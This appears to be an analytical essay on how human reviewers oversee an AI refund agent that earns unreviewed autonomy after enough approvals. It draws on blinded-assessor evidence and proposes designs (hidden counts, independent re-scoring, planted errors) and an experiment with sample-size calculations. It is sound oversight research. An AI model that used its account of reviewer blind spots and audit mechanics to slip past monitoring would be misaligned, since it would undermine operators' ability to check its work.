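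The unblinded assessors recorded fewer failures in both groups of patients, but the gap was larger among those who had received the new treatment.

| Patients | Failures recorded by blinded assessors | Failures recorded by unblinded assessors | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| New treatment | 649 | 421 | −35% |
| Comparison treatment | 686 | 563 | −18% |

Some blinded assessors worked from photographs, while unblinded assessors saw the patient. This could explain part of the gap, though differences like this didn't clearly affect the overall result.

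In the typical trial, changing the verdict on 3 per cent of patients would have removed the bias. Three per cent of 250 refunds is seven or eight, and Legion Health's first pass mark in Utah allows only four disagreements in 250. A shift too small to notice in day-to-day work could therefore decide whether a system qualifies.

The result was similar when assessors used a rating scale instead of a yes-or-no verdict. Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2013), in *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with measurement scale outcomes*, found that unblinded assessors exaggerated the benefit by 68 per cent across 16 trials, although the confidence interval ran from 14 to 230 per cent.

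Other reviews suggest that the bias depends on what people are judging. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* reports almost no effect of blinding when subjective and objective outcomes are combined. *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* compared 858 trials and found that blinding assessors made no difference to the estimated harms of drugs, even when the harms were subjective. These analyses mostly compare different trials, which is weaker evidence than two assessors judging the same patients. *The impact of blinding on trial results* likewise treats comparisons within trials as more reliable, and concludes that unblinded assessors probably do overstate benefits.

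The evidence suggests that, for refunds, hiding information would matter most in judgment calls, such as whether a customer's story is plausible, and less when the tracking record settles the question.

Assessors in a blinded trial know that they are working on a trial and what its result will decide, but not which patients received the new treatment. Such trials therefore support hiding which verdicts help the agent, but give little support to hiding the promotion policy itself. An operator could copy this design by mixing the agent's proposed refunds with refunds prepared by staff, without labelling either. Reviewers would know the policy, but not whether a given refund counted towards the agent's promotion. This requires a supply of refunds prepared by staff, and reviewers might recognise the agent's writing style.

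### Designs between telling and withholding

Several other designs also tell reviewers the truth while limiting what they can do with it. The table compares five of them.

| Design | Distortion it targets | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell reviewers the policy but hide the running count | Leniency or strictness that grows near the threshold | Reviewers can't tell how much one approval matters | Indirect: exam markers and loan officers adjusted results near a cut-off they could see |
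| Ask separately whether the case is sound and whether the system is ready | Verdicts used as votes | An extra question, and somebody has to act on the answers | Indirect: the wording of a question changes people's verdicts |
| Leave promotion to people who did not review | Hope or fear of triggering the promotion | Delay, and a manager's time | Proposals, but no test |
| Re-score a random sample independently | Leniency and strictness, whatever caused them | A second reviewer's time | The strongest: comparisons of blinded and unblinded assessors, and central exam marking |
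| Plant errors | Undetected loss of attention | Time spent on fake cases, and possibly reviewers' goodwill | They measure detection directly, but may also change it |

The operator can't hide the number of approvals from a reviewer who works alone, because that reviewer can keep count. In a team of ten, each person sees about 25 of the 250 approvals and can only guess at the total. The operator could make guessing harder by choosing a random threshold between 200 and 300, or by basing promotion on a random sample of verdicts that it selects afterwards. Rotating reviewers, which Yu and colleagues recommend to prevent habituation, would also make guessing harder.

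Yu and colleagues also suggest showing reviewers how their own approval rate has changed, next to data on defects found later. A team could do this and still hide the live team total, because the two numbers have different uses. Reviewers can use their own rate, shown a month late with the defects beside it, to check whether they have been missing things, while the live total mainly shows them how close the agent is to promotion. In a very small team, however, a reviewer could work out one number from the other. Nobody seems to have tested either display.

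A company could ask reviewers separately whether a refund is sound and whether the agent is ready for more autonomy. A reviewer who thinks the refund is sound but distrusts the agent could then say both. The second question could appear once every 50 refunds, so it needn't take much time. But if approvals still trigger the promotion automatically, a reviewer determined to prevent it has the same reason as before to reject sound refunds, so the answer on readiness must have some influence on the promotion decision.

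Reviewers may still connect the two questions when they appear separately on the screen, so it may work better to put them to different people. Balagopalan and colleagues found that people judged the facts differently only if they had never seen the rule, regardless of which question came first.

If a manager who reviewed none of the refunds decides whether to promote the agent, no single approval can trigger the promotion. Hsu and colleagues propose a stricter check for banks, in which an independent assessor repeats the bank's own tests on the agent before verifying the bank's claims about it. If the agent fails a safety requirement, the assessor cannot verify the claims, even if the agent's average performance is high. A manager who looks only at the approval count would add little, since the promotion would in effect still depend on that count.

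This design might not make reviewers neutral. Students in Kaplan and Krupa's mock trial were reluctant to convict when somebody else controlled a severe punishment, and reviewers might likewise hesitate to approve if they didn't trust the manager to be careful. Using uninvolved assessors wouldn't guarantee neutrality either. Hróbjartsson and colleagues found no significant link between how involved unblinded assessors were in a trial and how biased they were, although 21 trials are too few to rule one out.

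A second reviewer should re-score a sample of both approvals and rejections without seeing the first verdict or the count. In Utah, a second physician looked only at the renewals that the first had questioned. Re-scoring can correct the record whatever the first reviewer's motive was, and reviewers who know about it have less reason to skew a verdict. But they may also be less careful if they expect a colleague to catch their mistakes, so the operator should use the sample to measure errors and not present it as a safeguard against them.

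Small samples can be falsely reassuring. Suppose 2 per cent of approved refunds are faulty and the second reviewer catches 60 per cent of the faults. In a sample of 100 approvals, that reviewer would find no faults about 30 per cent of the time. Yu and colleagues suggest rechecking approvals by reviewers who approve many changes in a row. This would save time but also flag people who have done nothing wrong. If 1 per cent of refunds are faulty, a perfect reviewer will correctly approve all of any given 100 refunds 37 per cent of the time.

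**Planting errors.** The operator can use the share of planted errors that reviewers catch to estimate their detection rate, and so judge how much a clean record proves. If ten reviewers catch 15 of 25 planted errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39 to 81 per cent, which would put the upper limit on the fault rate after 250 clean approvals anywhere from 3.1 down to 1.5 per cent. Planting 200 errors would narrow the range for the detection rate to about 48 to 72 per cent, but in a trial of only 250 refunds it would nearly double the reviewers' work.

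The kind of error planted also affects the result. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, people who used the standard display of an agent's steps missed small errors with large effects. An operator that plants only obvious errors, such as a $6,000 refund for a $60 parcel, will overestimate how well its reviewers do. Planting also makes errors more common, which may keep reviewers more alert than they will be once the planting stops. The operator has to leave planted cases out of the promotion count, or catching them will make the agent look worse than it is.

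An operator could combine these designs by telling reviewers about the policy from the first refund onward, hiding the count, giving the promotion decision to someone else, and supplying that person with re-scored samples and detection rates. This arrangement seems best on present evidence, but that evidence comes largely from exams, loans and clinical trials.

### An experiment that would answer the question

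No published experiment appears to have tested the effect directly yet, but one would not be hard to run. Reviewers would check 200 proposed refunds in random order, 20 of them with planted errors. The experimenters would randomly assign each reviewer to one of four groups. All reviewers would see a running count of the agent's refunds that reviewers had approved, starting at 4,750.

| Group | What the screen adds |
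|---|---|
| No notice | Nothing |
| Notice | After enough approvals, the agent will issue refunds without review |
| Notice and counter | The same notice, with a count of 4,750 out of 20,000 |
| Counter near the threshold | The same notice, with a count of 4,750 out of 5,000 |

Comparing the first two groups would isolate the effect of knowing the policy. Comparing the second and third would show what a counter adds to the notice, and comparing the third and fourth would show the effect of being close to the threshold. Every group sees the same track record, so a difference between the last two couldn't arise from one agent seeming more experienced. The figures are large so that even a reviewer who approves all 200 refunds would bring the count only to 4,950, short of promotion.

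The promotion should be real, because people who know that their decisions have no real consequences may behave differently, as they seem to in studies of juries and performance ratings. The experimenters could set aside money for a small shop's refunds and let the agent issue them unchecked if it qualified and also passed a separate audit. They should tell the first group about the policy afterwards.

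### Measuring more than the detection rate

Suppose reviewers without a notice catch 10 of the 20 planted errors and reject 18 of the 180 sound refunds. Reviewers with a notice catch 12. This could happen in at least two ways.

| Reviewers | Planted errors caught (of 20) | Sound refunds rejected (of 180) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No notice | 10 | 18 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| Notice, looking harder | 12 | 18 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
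| Notice, only stricter | 12 | 27 | 1.3 | 0.4 |

The detection rate is the same in the last two rows, but the stricter reviewers reached it by refusing nine more sound refunds. The experiment therefore has to record verdicts on sound refunds, how long each reviewer spent on a case, and whether they opened the account history. Reviewers' confidence would be a poor substitute for these measures, since the interface in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* raised confidence without improving accuracy.

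Before the first refund, everyone should also say whether they want the agent promoted. Otherwise, opposite reactions could cancel out in the average and look like no effect.

### How many reviewers?

Suppose the notice raises the detection rate from 50 to 60 per cent. This is a plausible range, because people who approved each action in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* blocked about 60 per cent of overreaching actions. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each group needs

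n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) ÷ (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 385

decisions on planted errors. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance.

This formula assumes that the decisions are independent, but 20 decisions by one person are not, since a careful reviewer will tend to catch most of the errors and a careless one will miss most of them. If the correlation between two decisions by the same reviewer is 0.1, the number has to rise by a factor of

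1 + (20 − 1) × 0.1 = 2.9

This gives about 1,117 decisions, or 56 reviewers, in each group, and 224 reviewers altogether. The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption, so a small pilot should check it.

Planting more errors per reviewer helps little, so it is better to recruit more reviewers. Even with 40 errors each, the experiment would need 48 reviewers per group, because each additional verdict from the same person adds less new information.

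Detecting a rise of only 5 points, from 55 to 60 per cent, would take about 222 reviewers per group. To tell whether reviewers had become stricter, as in the last row of the table, the experimenters would need about 72 per group, enough to detect a rise in wrongly rejected refunds from 10 to 15 per cent with the same correlation. Because the design makes three comparisons between groups, a cautious analyst would demand stronger evidence from each, which raises the number needed for the original 10-point difference from 56 to 75 per group.

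If the notice makes opponents catch 10 points more and supporters 10 points fewer, about 56 reviewers per group would again be enough to detect the difference between the two reactions, provided the camps are equal in size. Having fewer people in each camp makes the estimate less precise, but the reactions differ by 20 points, and this doubled difference makes up for the lost precision.

With 75 reviewers in each of four groups and two minutes per refund, the experiment would take 2,000 hours of reviewing. At $20 an hour, that would cost $40,000, plus the refunds and the researchers' time.

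The planted errors would make one refund in ten faulty, which is probably far more than in a working queue, but at a fault rate of 1 per cent each reviewer would have to read 2,000 refunds to meet 20 faulty ones. The high rate may make reviewers in the experiment more alert than real ones, so a notice might have less room to improve their attention. An operator with many review teams could check this by showing the notice to randomly chosen teams for several months, with a few planted errors each week. This test would need more teams than the formula for individuals suggests, because colleagues influence one another and may tell other teams about the notice.
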